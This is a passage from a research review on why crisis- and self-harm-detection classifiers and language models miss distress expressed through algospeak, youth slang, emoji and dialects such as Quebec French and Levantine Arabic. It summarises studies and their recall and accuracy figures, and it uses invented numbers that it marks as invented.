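People in these communities also use code for reasons other than moderation, so lifting every restriction would not bring back all the plain words. *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities* (2025) describes research on Tumblr in which self-harm communities used terms that meant little to outsiders. The researchers suspected that the terms were meant to keep self-injury secret. A teenager hiding self-harm from a parent, for example, would have a reason to write in code even on an unmoderated platform. Slang of this kind also strengthens a group's sense of identity. *I just finally wanted to belong somewhere*, an interview study of people who had posted about their self-injury on Instagram, takes its title from the wish to belong.

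### Moderation as people imagine it

People outside the company rarely know which words a platform restricts, so they also alter words that it doesn't. This makes the loop harder to manage, because an operator can't predict all the variants from its list of blocked words. One of the TikTok creators admitted to "speculating" about what is on the list, and another was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the word "abortion". Calhoun told Yates that no public statistics exist on TikTok's moderation practices.

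The best numbers on coded words come from videos that retell the plots of films. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) collected 200,913 of these videos in Chinese from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also publish on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Software read the captions, and GPT-4o looked for words in which the creator had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters. Zhao checked the results by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos used at least one. These percentages are lower bounds because Zhao left out other ways of altering a word.

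Creators altered words about killing most often, in 5.5% of the places where they occurred, and words about death in 3.2%. These figures show how often people alter such words in harmless content. They are not evidence about people in distress, since the captions describe what happens in a film.

Douyin's vice president has said that its word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that many words are only rumoured to be sensitive, but creators kept altering them. Zhao also restored a sample of captions to plain wording and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left alone.

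Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation matter more than the moderation itself. The data fit this conclusion but cannot prove it, because Zhao could not see what Douyin restricts, and a company's denial is not conclusive. Creators also seem to respond to explicit rules. Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and creators altered such words 3.0% of the time in videos with paid advertisements, compared with 2.2% in their other videos from the same days. Across all words, alteration was slightly less common in videos with advertisements than in other videos, although Zhao had expected people with money at stake to alter more. Only 498 videos had paid advertisements, so these differences are uncertain.

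If people who write about self-harm behave similarly, a platform's list of blocked words will be a poor guide to the codes its users invent. Relaxing a rule may also have little effect for a long time, because people first have to notice the change and believe it. Operators would have to find new wording by reading what people write.

### What alteration costs the reader

Altering a message to evade moderation can also confuse the people it is meant for. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 English sentences, each making a common false claim about COVID-19. A researcher then altered important words in each sentence at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence. Doing this for seven kinds of alteration, including changed spellings, abbreviations, emoji and code words, produced 700 sentences.

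Seven language models then did two tasks. For detection, they judged whether a sentence contained misinformation. For comprehension, they tried to restore the original words. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration, β is the value of d at which the share has fallen to one half, and α sets how steeply the share falls.

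Rates of detection and comprehension generally fell as alteration increased. Detection fell consistently in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and type of alteration, and comprehension in 33. These counts don't measure the size of the declines.

The kind of alteration mattered more than the choice of model. Even with the heaviest respelling, GPT-4o-mini flagged over 80% of the sentences and could restore most of the words. Arbitrary code words, which are useful only to a writer whose readers already know them, were much harder. When a sentence contained just one, the same model could work out the original only 40% of the time, and detection also got worse.

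Fillies and colleagues expect people who share more background to tolerate more alteration, which means a higher β. Suppose α is 1 and a message has an alteration of 3. The values of β below are invented.

| Reader | β | Share understood or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the writer's community | 4 | 73% |
| Classifier before it has examples of the code | 2 | 27% |
| Classifier after training on examples | 3.5 | 62% |

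Community members understand most of the coded messages, while the classifier misses nearly three-quarters of them. Giving the classifier new examples closes much of this gap without any change in how people write, but the gap reopens when the community adopts another code.

Fillies and colleagues assume that a writer wants to reach as many people as possible and so has to stay understandable to strangers. Members of a self-harm community may want only each other to understand them, so they can use codes that nobody else could guess. The trade-off therefore probably limits public algospeak, such as "unalive", more than it limits private codes.

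The experiment is only a first step towards an answer for crisis messages. It used 20 original English sentences on a single subject and had no human readers. It measured "comprehension" by how well the models restored words, and a friend of the writer might do far better or worse. Most of the seven models date from 2024, so current ones may recover more. Detecting misinformation is also a different task from detecting a crisis. If arbitrary words replace the key terms in a claim about masks, the sentence may no longer make a recognisable claim, so a model that doesn't call it false is not clearly wrong.

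The researcher made up the alterations for the experiment. People were already using real code words online, and language models' training data may include thousands of examples of the better-known ones.

### When a code word becomes ordinary speech

A word like "unalive" gets easier for models to learn as it spreads, because public posts that use it and news articles that explain it end up in the training data for new models. Newer large language models can then decode it, and so can an encoder once someone retrains it. Codes that stay inside a small community may never become common enough for that. Codes that fade within months may be gone by the time an operator has collected and labelled examples.

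As a coded word becomes popular, it also tells us less about the person using it. Creators use "unalive" in videos that raise awareness of suicide, people can use it to discuss crime or the news, and teenagers use it in jokes. The 20,802 altered words about killing in Zhao's film captions describe characters in a plot. An operator who treated any disguised word for death as a sign of danger would flag many people who are not at risk.

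Suppose that, when a code word is new, 100 messages a week contain it and 40 of them come from people at risk. A rule that flags the word has a precision of 40%. A year later, 3,000 messages a week contain it and 90 come from people at risk. The rule still catches all 90, but its precision has dropped to 3%. These numbers are invented, because none of these studies measured how the uses of "unalive" changed. The word now appears in more messages from people at risk than before, so the operator can't ignore it. The classifier has to use the rest of each message to identify those 90.

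## Youth slang, exaggeration and emoji

A teenager who writes "this exam is killing me" is almost certainly fine, but one who writes "I want to kill myself lol" may be joking or may mean it. Crisis-detection classifiers flag exaggeration from people who are not at risk and miss real distress expressed in light or joking words.

### Why a lower threshold trades one error for the other

In *I'm gonna KMS* ("KMS" is short for "kill myself"), Ali, Qadir and colleagues (2024) studied private Instagram messages that Americans aged 13 to 21 donated to research between 2020 and 2022. They found language about suicide or self-harm in 1,224 conversations from 151 people. In most of these, nobody meant any harm, and the young people were exaggerating feelings that ranged from joy to stress, or being funny. But some conversations came from people in immediate danger, and in others friends were trying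 to help them.

A classifier trained on messages like these gives less weight to even the plainest words for suicide, and lowers the score further when a message shows signs of joking. The invented classifier from earlier, in which "kill" has a weight of 1.6, gives "I want to kill myself" a score of 0.75. Suppose "lol" has a weight of −1.5 because it mostly appears in harmless messages. "I want to kill myself lol" then scores 0.40. If the classifier counts "killing" as a form of "kill", "this exam is killing me" also scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses the message about suicide, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 flags the one about the exam as well.

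The same problem arises across many messages. Suppose 100 sincere messages and 250 jokes use much the same words, and the classifier's scores for each group follow a bell curve. The sincere messages score higher on average, but only by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

| | Sincere messages flagged (of 100) | Jokes flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50 | 40 |
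| Middle threshold | 69 | 77 |
| Low threshold | 84 | 125 |
| High threshold, with more context | 84 | 40 |

Going from the high threshold to the low one catches 34 more sincere messages and wrongly flags 85 more jokes. In the last row, extra information, such as a friend's reply, doubles the distance between the two averages, and the classifier catches the same 34 messages without additional false alarms.

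Under a language model policy in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), the model should not flag "This is killing me" when it is clearly an exaggeration about stress. That rule seems safe, but the policy also excludes "I can't take this anymore" when someone is talking about a relationship or a job, so the model could miss a person whose breakup has made them suicidal. The prompt in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) has the model judge separately whether a text expresses suicidal intent and whether its language is metaphorical or exaggerated. This is probably the better approach, since someone can exaggerate and still be in danger.

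### Jokes and disclosures in private Instagram messages

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) measured how well a classifier can tell exaggeration from genuine risk. They used the conversations from Ali and colleagues' study, which that team had divided by topic into 2,019 "subconversations" with 35,963 messages in total. Each subconversation is labeled Self if people disclose their own suicidal thoughts or self-harm, Other if they discuss someone else's, or Hyperbole if they are joking or exaggerating.

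Qadir and colleagues report 1,262 Self and 498 Hyperbole subconversations in their text, but their table swaps the two numbers. The table is almost certainly right, because Ali and colleagues found that exaggeration and humour were the most common uses, and the published recall figures roughly match the published accuracy only with the table's counts. By those counts, Hyperbole makes up 62.5% of the subconversations, Self 24.7% and Other 12.8%.

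The first task was to decide whether a message contained language about suicide or self-harm. The best model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of the encoder BERT, which had 99% accuracy and 0.98 recall. The task was fairly easy because Qadir and colleagues had found most of the candidate conversations by searching for keywords. When they removed the keywords from the messages, accuracy dropped to 88% and precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, though recall was still 0.95.

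The task also differs from what a crisis service needs, since a joke about homework counts as a correct detection. Only about a quarter of the subconversations in this collection contain a personal disclosure.

DistilBERT then had to choose among the three labels. Its accuracy was 89% when it had a single message and 91% when it had the whole subconversation, typically 15 to 20 messages. Recall varied much more between the labels:

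| | Single message | With surrounding conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, Self | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Recall, Other | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Recall, Hyperbole | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, all labels | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The classifier was 89% accurate but missed 27% of the personal disclosures. Accuracy gives every example the same weight, and most of the examples were hyperbole, so a program that labelled everything Hyperbole would be 62.5% accurate without ever finding anyone at risk.

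Giving the classifier the surrounding conversation helped most with the Other category. Recall for the Self category rose by six points, but the classifier still missed about one in five of those disclosures, and it misclassified slightly more jokes as serious.

The other person's replies were an important part of the context. The classifier labeled the message "And want to kill myself" as exaggeration at first, but corrected the label when it was also given the friend's plea not to do it. In another exchange, a friend's laughter showed that an alarming message was playful. Someone writing to a chatbot has no friend in the conversation to react, so context may help less.

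Qadir and colleagues list 83 errors. The classifier labelled a personal disclosure as hyperbole in 39 of them and made the opposite mistake in only 15, even though the collection had two and a half times as many examples of hyperbole as of personal disclosure. The classifier probably favours the harmless reading because that reading was usually right in its training data.

Wording helped somewhat to tell the labels apart. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "if" pointed to Self, while rude or aggressive language was more common in Hyperbole. But one participant's account of verbal abuse by a partner also scored high for toxicity. Qadir and colleagues warn that a filter treating such language as humour could discard real disclosures.

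The researchers also found that male participants used hyperbole more often than expected, and that nonbinary participants more often disclosed their own experiences. A classifier that learned the first pattern could be too quick to treat boys' disclosures as jokes. They did not publish recall by sex, and with only 30 male and 14 nonbinary participants, the figures would have been imprecise.

The recall figures may be too high. Qadir and colleagues roughly doubled their collection by adding reworded copies of the texts, and they set aside a fifth of the data for testing. Their 83 errors at about 90% accuracy imply a test set of around 800 examples, which is a fifth of the enlarged collection, not the original. If versions of the same conversation ended up in both the training and test data, recall on new conversations would be lower.

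The labels are uncertain too, because researchers assigned them without asking the young people what they had meant. Two coders agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was relevant (0.76 out of 1), but nobody calculated how well they agreed on whether someone was joking. When the participants donated their messages, they marked 12 conversations as self-injury, while research assistants marked 394. The participants may have flagged only what made them feel unsafe, but the gap still suggests that outsiders' labels can differ a lot from young people's own. In the printed example of a disclosure that the classifier took for hyperbole, the exchange is so jokey that the researchers' label could be wrong.

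For slang, the larger problem is how the conversations were selected. Ali and colleagues built their search list from earlier research, slang dictionaries and an initial look at the messages. A disclosure in words they didn't know could be included only if a participant or research assistant had flagged it. Qadir and colleagues say that the classifier handled "kms" because it was frequent, but that it may miss rarer or newer terms. So the recall of 0.73 mostly measures detection of distress in words researchers already knew, and recall for unfamiliar slang is probably worse.

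### How little adults and older models know of new slang

Adults usually choose the keywords and label the messages, and many of them don't know the slang. For *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos popular with children born since 2010. Mehta was a student at a Californian middle school. The researchers tested 24 volunteers aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models on what the expressions meant, how their meaning changed with context, and what harm they could conceal.

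| Correct (%) | Aged 11–14 | Moderators | Parents | Claude | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | 98 | 72 | 68 | 68 | 64 | 62 | 58 |
| Meaning in context | 96 | 45 | 42 | 56 | 52 | 49 | 42 |
| Possible harm | 92 | 38 | 35 | 42 | 38 | 36 | 33 |

The moderators were no better than GPT-4 at recognising possible harm, although this was their job. If people like them labelled a service's training messages, the classifier would learn their mistakes. Parents had particular trouble with new slang, understanding 31% of expressions less than three months old, compared with 68% of the whole list.

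The children's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. Mehta and Giunchiglia judged answers against interpretations that young people had validated, which gave the children an advantage. The groups also did different tasks. The children saw screenshots from the platforms and the moderators had realistic cases, but the models got only the expression and general questions about it.

"Let him cook", one of the expressions in the test, can be encouragement or mockery, depending on who says it and when. The harms tested were harassment and manipulation, so the results don't show how often anyone would miss a suicidal teenager. The models are also old, and current ones would probably recognise most of these expressions.

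The differences in detection between kinds of risk may last longer than the scores themselves. The models identified 66–76% of direct risks, but only 38–49% of those hidden behind slang or humour and 32–42% of those expressed in words whose meaning had changed. Newer training data should help with the last group until meanings change again. It may help less with jokes, where a model can recognise every word and still fail to detect whether the writer is serious.

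### What emoji add

In a short message, an emoji may be the only sign of tone. In *Just a Scratch* (2025), Ghosh, Singh and colleagues gave language models a table of 100 emoji to help them interpret posts about self-harm. The table lists each emoji's usual meaning and its meaning in such posts, and rates its chance of appearing in casual and serious mentions as low, medium or high. The broken heart is rated medium for casual use and high for serious use. The face with tears of joy is rated high for casual use but medium for serious use, with a note that people often use it to mask pain.

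The team tested the table on SHINES, a dataset of 5,206 posts. Of these, 4,206 came from Reddit, mainly from forums on mental health and self-harm. ChatGPT wrote the other 1,000. Annotators corrected the emoji in the ChatGPT posts, and the researchers used those posts only for training. Annotators also decided whether each post in the dataset was about self-harm and marked phrases in it as casual mentions or serious intent. The researchers then fine-tuned three small language models to do both tasks.

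Adding the emoji meanings raised Llama 3's F1 score for recognising self-harm posts from 0.84 to 0.88. The other two models, which specialise in mental health, gained four and two points. When the team moved emoji around or swapped them at random in a fifth of the training posts that contained them, the F1 score dropped by 2.5%, which suggests that the models use emoji.

It is less clear whether this would help a young person who jokes about real distress, because SHINES has hardly any such cases. All 2,707 posts that were not about self-harm contained a casual mention, but only 34 of the 2,499 posts about self-harm did. The emoji were divided almost as neatly. The one used most often with casual mentions appeared with them 706 times and with serious intent only twice. Ghosh and colleagues also say that sarcastic emoji were rare in their data. The gain could be much smaller in ordinary teenage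 messages, where the same laughing face can follow a joke or a confession.

The posts also averaged 206 words, which gives a model far more context than a text message does. Even so, the two mental-health models classified a post that began "Struggling with self-harm again" as not being about self-harm, while Llama 3 classified it correctly. The mental-health models' explanations cited the post's hopeful language and theme of recovery.

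Emoji change meaning as words do, so a fixed table of their meanings will go out of date. The table by Ghosh and colleagues covers uses from 2010 to 2024. An operator who relied on it today would need to check it with young people before using it and keep checking it afterwards.

### Tests of current models

No test published by early December 2026 appears to measure separately how well current language models interpret youth slang in crisis messages.

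*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in conversations with 18 chatbots, with instructions to write short, casual messages using age-appropriate shorthand. The chatbots missed the simulated teenagers' indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases. Telling a chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first did not lower this figure.

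But Mock and colleagues varied what the teenagers disclosed and how they reacted, without testing the same messages in plain English, so it is unclear how many of the failures were due to slang. Clinicians rated the realism of a sample of the conversations, but no teenagers checked the wording. *The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) reports that three free chatbots tested by the safety company Alice handled obvious distress better than coded youth language, but it gives no failure rates and no comparison with plain wording.

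*FigSIM* (2026) tests whether models can identify metaphors, puns and irony in memes about suicide, and judge how severe the suicide risk is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on figurative language and Gemini 3 Pro did best on severity, so the model that is best at recognizing joking language may not be the best at judging risk. The test's categories do not include slang.

The clearest test of new slang is about drugs. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026), researchers simulated new slang terms and asked four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the posts about opioids. The models were almost always right when they picked out a post (average precision 0.98), but they missed about two in five of the opioid posts (average recall 0.59). Two word lists did even worse.

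If the same is true of crisis messages, unfamiliar slang will cause many more misses than false alarms. This is only a guess, because a post about drugs may contain quite different clues from a message about despair.

To measure how slang affects crisis detection, researchers would need messages whose meaning young people had confirmed, each written once in plain words and once in slang. The effect of the slang would be the difference in recall between the two versions. The test would also need joking messages in both styles, because otherwise a model that flagged every message would appear to handle slang perfectly.

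## What language models know of Quebec French and other dialects

Language models struggle with new slang because few people had written it down when developers collected the training text. Quebec French is centuries old, but most models still understand it less well than the French of France. Researchers call this kind of difference the dialect gap. They have measured it for Quebec French by testing models on idioms and regional words, but these tests don't show whether a model would detect that someone is in distress. Studies of distress in other dialects address that question more directly, though their results are harder to interpret.

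### Where the dialect gap comes from

One reason language models have limited knowledge of Quebec French is a shortage of text. For *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) collected 86.6 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of Quebec French from nine sources to train existing models further. Similar projects used 445 million tokens for Catalan, 4.2 billion for Basque and at least 600 billion for Arabic. Less than 1% of the Quebec collection was transcribed speech, and 2.5% was YouTube comments, where the team expected more youthful writing. Wikipedia and books dating from 1800 to 1960 together made up over half.

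These figures show what one team could obtain, and commercial models may have been trained on far more. But France has over seven times as many people as Quebec, so the French-language web pages used to train a model probably include much more text from France than from Quebec.

The shortage matters most for idioms. Quebec French and the French of France share most of their grammar, so what a model learns from one largely carries over to the other, but it has to learn idioms one by one. "Attache ta tuque avec de la broche" literally means "fasten your winter hat with wire" and is used to tell someone to brace themselves. "Lâcher son fou" is roughly "to let go of one's madman" and means to let loose and have fun. A classifier that took this second idiom literally might wrongly flag someone who was looking forward to Friday night.

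Other expressions use familiar words in another sense or spelling. Three common ways to say in Quebec that one is unwell, exhausted or fed up show how a reader from France could go wrong:

| Expression | Meaning in Quebec | What a reader from France might think |
|---|---|---|
| Je file pas | I don't feel well | I'm not leaving |
| Chu à boutte | I'm exhausted, I can't take any more | Unclear until read aloud as "je suis à bout" |
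| Chu tanné | I'm fed up | Tanned like leather, or pestered |

"Je file pas" is the most likely of the three to mislead a classifier. In France, "je file" means "I'm off", so the model has a well-established harmless meaning for the verb, and an operator who counts unfamiliar words won't notice the problem. With "chu à boutte", the spelling is the main difficulty, because "à bout" also means exhausted in France. None of the three proves a crisis. Someone can say "je file pas" about a cold, so even a classifier that knows the expression needs the rest of the message.

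Many people in Quebec write informal messages the way they speak. "Chu" stands for "je suis", and "boutte" is "bout" with the normally silent t pronounced. An encoder may split such spellings into fragments or confuse them with other words. "Chu" is also the past participle of an old verb meaning "to fall", and CHU is the abbreviation for a university hospital.

English words add another difficulty. In an invented message such as "chu down, j'ai pus de drive" ("I'm down, I've got no drive left"), both words that convey the mood are English, and "pus" is a spoken form of "plus". A list of standard French phrases would probably match nothing in it. A service that detects the language before choosing a French or English classifier could also choose the wrong one.

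### A test of Quebec idioms

Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to compare how well language models understand expressions from Quebec and France in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*. They collected 4,633 Quebec expressions and 171 single words from dictionaries and websites, along with 4,938 expressions from France. For each item, a model had to choose the right definition from ten. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong definitions, software rejected those too close to the right one, and the team checked the rest by hand.

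They gave the test to 111 models and checked whether each model's two scores for expressions differed by more than chance would explain. The usual formula for such a comparison is:

Z = (p_F − p_Q) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_F + 1/n_Q))

Here p_F and p_Q are the shares of correct answers for France and Quebec, p is the share for both sets combined, and n_F and n_Q are the numbers of expressions. Beauchemin and colleagues counted a difference as significant if Z was above 3.29 or below −3.29, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons.

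By this standard, 73 of the models (65.77%) did worse on Quebec expressions, 10 (9.01%) did better, and 28 showed no significant difference. Almost all of those ten still got less than 20% of the Quebec expressions right, while random guessing would get about 10% right. The one clear exception was a reasoning version of Qwen3, which got 64% of the Quebec expressions and 56% of the expressions from France right.

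| Correct (%) | Quebec words | Quebec expressions | Expressions from France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 85.1 | 80.7 | 99.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 74.9 | 53.9 | 81.5 |
| Chocolatine 2 14B | 12.3 | 11.3 | 72.1 |
| Random guessing | 12.3 | 9.9 | 10.4 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored best on both Quebec tests, but it still got 4.6% of the Quebec expressions wrong and only 1.0% of those from France. The formula gives a Z of about 10.9. Gemini 3 Pro scored best on expressions from France but missed nearly one in five from Quebec. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

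Suppose one in five crisis messages depends on an idiom, and a model misses the message whenever it doesn't know the idiom. Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses, so if a model guesses among ten answers whenever it doesn't know, a score of a means it knows a share of (a − 0.1)/0.9. Claude Opus 4.1 would miss about 10 of every 1,000 crisis messages from Quebec for this reason, compared with 2 from France. Aya Expanse 32B, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, would miss about 103 from Quebec and 41 from France. The one-in-five share is invented, and a real message usually contains other clues, so these numbers only illustrate how much the choice of model could matter.

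The difference between the two scores probably overstates the dialect gap somewhat. The expressions from France came mainly from a book of the French public's favourites, while those from Quebec came mainly from a general dictionary, which may contain more rare or old-fashioned ones. Beauchemin and colleagues haven't yet tested people, so nobody knows how many of the 4,633 expressions a teenager in Montreal would recognise. However, some models may have seen the answers in training, which could have raised their scores, because some of the source material is on public websites.

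The lowest scores should not be taken at face value either. Over a third of the models did worse than random guessing on at least one of the Quebec tests, which the researchers attribute partly to confusion with standard French. But many of those models also did badly on expressions from France, and one scored exactly 0%, very likely because it failed to answer in the required format. The small French-English model CroissantLLM got 10.6% of the Quebec expressions right in this test. It scored 27.5 on a slightly different measure when another team compared the probabilities it gave to each definition.

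### Why reasoning and general French training did not close the gap

The 43 models that developers market as reasoning models did no better as a group and were spread almost evenly over the low, middle and high scorers. Most differences in the table between closely related models with and without reasoning are small, such as 85.0% against 83.9% for DeepSeek and 83.1% against 84.8% for Grok 4 Fast. Beauchemin and colleagues explain that reasoning can't give a model the meaning of an idiom it hasn't learned.

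That is convincing for this test, which presents each expression on its own. But someone who writes "je file pas" to a helpline might add that they haven't slept or eaten, and a model could use that to rule out the reading "I'm not leaving". The test therefore measures what models have memorised more than what they could infer from a whole message.

The eight models that specialise in French didn't do well either, and none was among the top scorers. The developers of two of them, Chocolatine and French-Alpaca, used English text machine-translated into standard French. Chocolatine 2 got 72% of the expressions from France right but did about as well as guessing on those from Quebec. Some other models of its size got about a third of the Quebec expressions right, so something besides missing vocabulary may have gone wrong. Still, a model that does well on French from France won't necessarily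 understand Quebec French.

Proprietary models averaged 83% on the Quebec expressions, while open models averaged only 35%, even after the researchers left out the lowest-scoring group. A helpline that doesn't want to send confidential messages to an outside company may therefore have to accept lower accuracy, unless its hardware is powerful enough to run a larger open model. The researchers could run only models of up to about 32 billion parameters on their own hardware, but larger open models that they reached through online services, such as GLM-4.5, scored above 80%.

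### Adding Quebec text can make a model worse

An obvious remedy is to train a model further on text from Quebec. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, did this with nine open models, giving each 30 million tokens per experiment. They gave one version of each model only formal text (books, Wikipedia and news) and another only informal text (forums, comments and transcribed speech).

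Training on informal text lowered the score on Quebec expressions in eight of the nine models, with an average drop of 4.0 points, and raised the score on expressions from France in all nine. An operator who checked only the score on expressions from France would conclude that the training had worked.

CroissantLLM gained the most from formal text, which raised its score on Quebec expressions from 27.5 to 35.7. Informal text raised it only to 28.2. Doubling the amount of mixed text did not improve the score further. Removing the books from the mix erased most of the gain, but removing Wikipedia, which was twice as large, made no difference.

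Despite this result, informal writing could still be useful for crisis detection. The expressions in the test come mostly from dictionaries, so it isn't surprising that books published before 1960 helped. Two-thirds of the informal text came from a single web forum, and only about 6% came from YouTube comments. A model could have learned current expressions from the forum without scoring higher, because the test may not include them.

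The training also lowered CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no questions about French passages, which fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text. There were only 178 questions, but the score fell by at least 10 points with every training mix the researchers tried. A model that learns more idioms but gets worse at reading passages could still miss more people at risk. An operator would have to measure both skills, then test the classifier itself on real messages.

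### Recognising a regional word is not understanding it

A newer benchmark, *QFrBLiMa* (Chaoui and Khoury, 2026), tests instead whether a model can pick the Quebec sentence from two with the same meaning. Chaoui and Khoury took 241 pairs of terms from the Quebec government's terminology dictionary, each with one term associated with Quebec and one with France. They wrote five pairs of sentences for each pair of terms, 1,205 in all. In one pair, somebody finishes a thousand-piece jigsaw, which is a "casse-tête" in Quebec and a "puzzle" in France.

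Eight language models were given each pair of sentences twice, in opposite orders. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right both times for 93.53% of the pairs, compared with about 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 67% for GPT-5.4. Three of the smaller models were right both times for 7–12% of the pairs, because they mostly chose whichever sentence came first.

The researchers also fine-tuned five encoders on 751,288 labelled samples to tell Quebec text from French text. The best, CamemBERT, scored the Quebec sentence higher in 72.45% of the pairs. That figure is not directly comparable with Gemini's because an encoder scores each sentence separately and would get half of the pairs right by chance, while a language model choosing at random would get both orders right only a quarter of the time.

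CamemBERT's F1 score for telling Quebec French from France French was 97.6% on unseen samples from the sources it was trained on. The score dropped to 59.2% when the model had to label each benchmark sentence separately. It had probably learned to recognise topics and sources, such as an article about a Quebec town, more than the dialect. A crisis-detection classifier could do the same if most of the crisis messages in its training data came from one service and most of the harmless ones from another.

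A model doesn't need to understand distress to pass this test, and it can fail even if it understands every word. Qwen3 8B correctly identified the two differing terms in 87% of its answers, but chose the wrong sentence in about half of those answers. Many of the terms are technical, and none of the examples the researchers discuss is about feelings. But some terms are familiar words with a second meaning, and these caused some of the most persistent errors. "Chercheur" normally means "researcher", but in one pair it refers to someone with a role in a fire evacuation. In 21 of 40 combinations of model and sentence, the model failed to pick the Quebec sentence in either order.

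To calculate recall by group, an operator has to know which messages are in Quebec French, and few people state their dialect. A model as good as Gemini might help sort the messages, but the operator would first have to check it on real ones, because many short messages contain no regional words.

### Suicide risk in Lebanese helpline calls

More direct evidence comes from Lebanon's national helpline, whose callers speak Levantine Arabic. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* compared classifiers on automatic transcripts of the calls and on a language model's English translations of those transcripts. High risk meant more specific suicidal thoughts, such as an intent or a plan, and operators had recorded it in 18 of the 60 calls in its test set.

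AceGPT 70B, a model specialised in Arabic, found none of the 18 in the original transcripts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 237 calls, it found 12, with three false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, found 11 in the English translations before fine-tuning and 16 afterwards, with six false alarms. With so few calls, the uncertainty ranges for 12 and 16 overlap widely.

A fairer comparison is between the two versions for the same model. This table gives the number of high-risk calls, out of 18, that each model found after fine-tuning:

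| Model | Arabic transcript | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 16 |
| AceGPT 8B | 6 | 14 |
| AceGPT 70B | 12 | 12 |

Four of the five models found more of the high-risk calls in English than in Arabic, and the fifth found the same number in both. Part of this difference may come from the threshold each model used for answering yes. Qwen2.5 14B ranked the calls better in Arabic (an AUC of 0.88, against 0.82 in English), although it found fewer of the high-risk ones. All five models were tested on the same 18 callers, so their results are not independent.

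Without the same calls in standard Arabic, the comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of Arabic. The researchers fine-tuned four encoders on the Arabic transcripts. The two that had been pretrained on dialect found 11 and 15 of the high-risk calls, and the other two found 14 and 15, so pretraining on dialect gave no clear advantage.

*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) compares language models' general knowledge in dialect and in standard Arabic. People translated more than 3,000 questions into five dialects, including Syrian, a Levantine dialect. Nineteen models scored substantially lower on the dialect versions than in standard Arabic or English. Some of this gap probably carries over to crisis calls, but general-knowledge scores don't measure how many callers a classifier would miss.

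Among calls with less specific suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead with no reported plan, AceGPT 70B found 5 of 39 in Arabic and Llama found 15 of 39 in English before fine-tuning. Even the best fine-tuned models separated these calls less well than the high-risk ones. The researchers suggest that people talk about milder suicidal thoughts indirectly, in words that overlap with general distress. If so, dialect may matter most for these callers, because they use fewer plain words that a classifier could recognize.

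### Depression language among Black and white Americans

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 Americans who shared their Facebook posts and completed a standard depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were white, and the two groups were similar in age and proportion of women. The researchers trained separate models on each group's posts and measured the correlation between the models' predictions and the questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

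| Correlation with depression score | White test group | Black test group |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on white users' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Model trained on Black users' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The model trained on white users' posts explained about 15% of the variation in depression among white users (r = 0.392) but less than 2% among Black users. Use of "I", "me" and "my" rose with the severity of depression among white users but not among Black users, who used these words more than white users overall.

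Training on Black users' posts didn't help at all, so the problem is probably not just that the training data had too few Black users. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice.

In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, the psychologist Julian De Freitas (2024) argues that the setting is a better explanation, because Facebook posts are public and people who face racism may keep their distress for more private conversations. He adds that BERT, the encoder in the study, learned from books and Wikipedia, while newer models learned from many more kinds of writing.

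The first point is plausible, and if it's right, the gap could be smaller on a helpline. The second can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations in the table come from models based on word counts, short phrases and topics, and BERT did even worse for both groups. But a newer model might pick up signs of depression that all of these methods missed.

The depression study measured race, not dialect. Many Black Americans don't write in African American English, and the researchers didn't record who did. Dorn and colleagues found that a popular encoder missed far more sadness in dialect tweets, which is closer to the question, but they studied emotions in general, and the depression study wasn't about crises. The two studies give an operator good reason to measure recall by group, but the operator can't predict the result from them.

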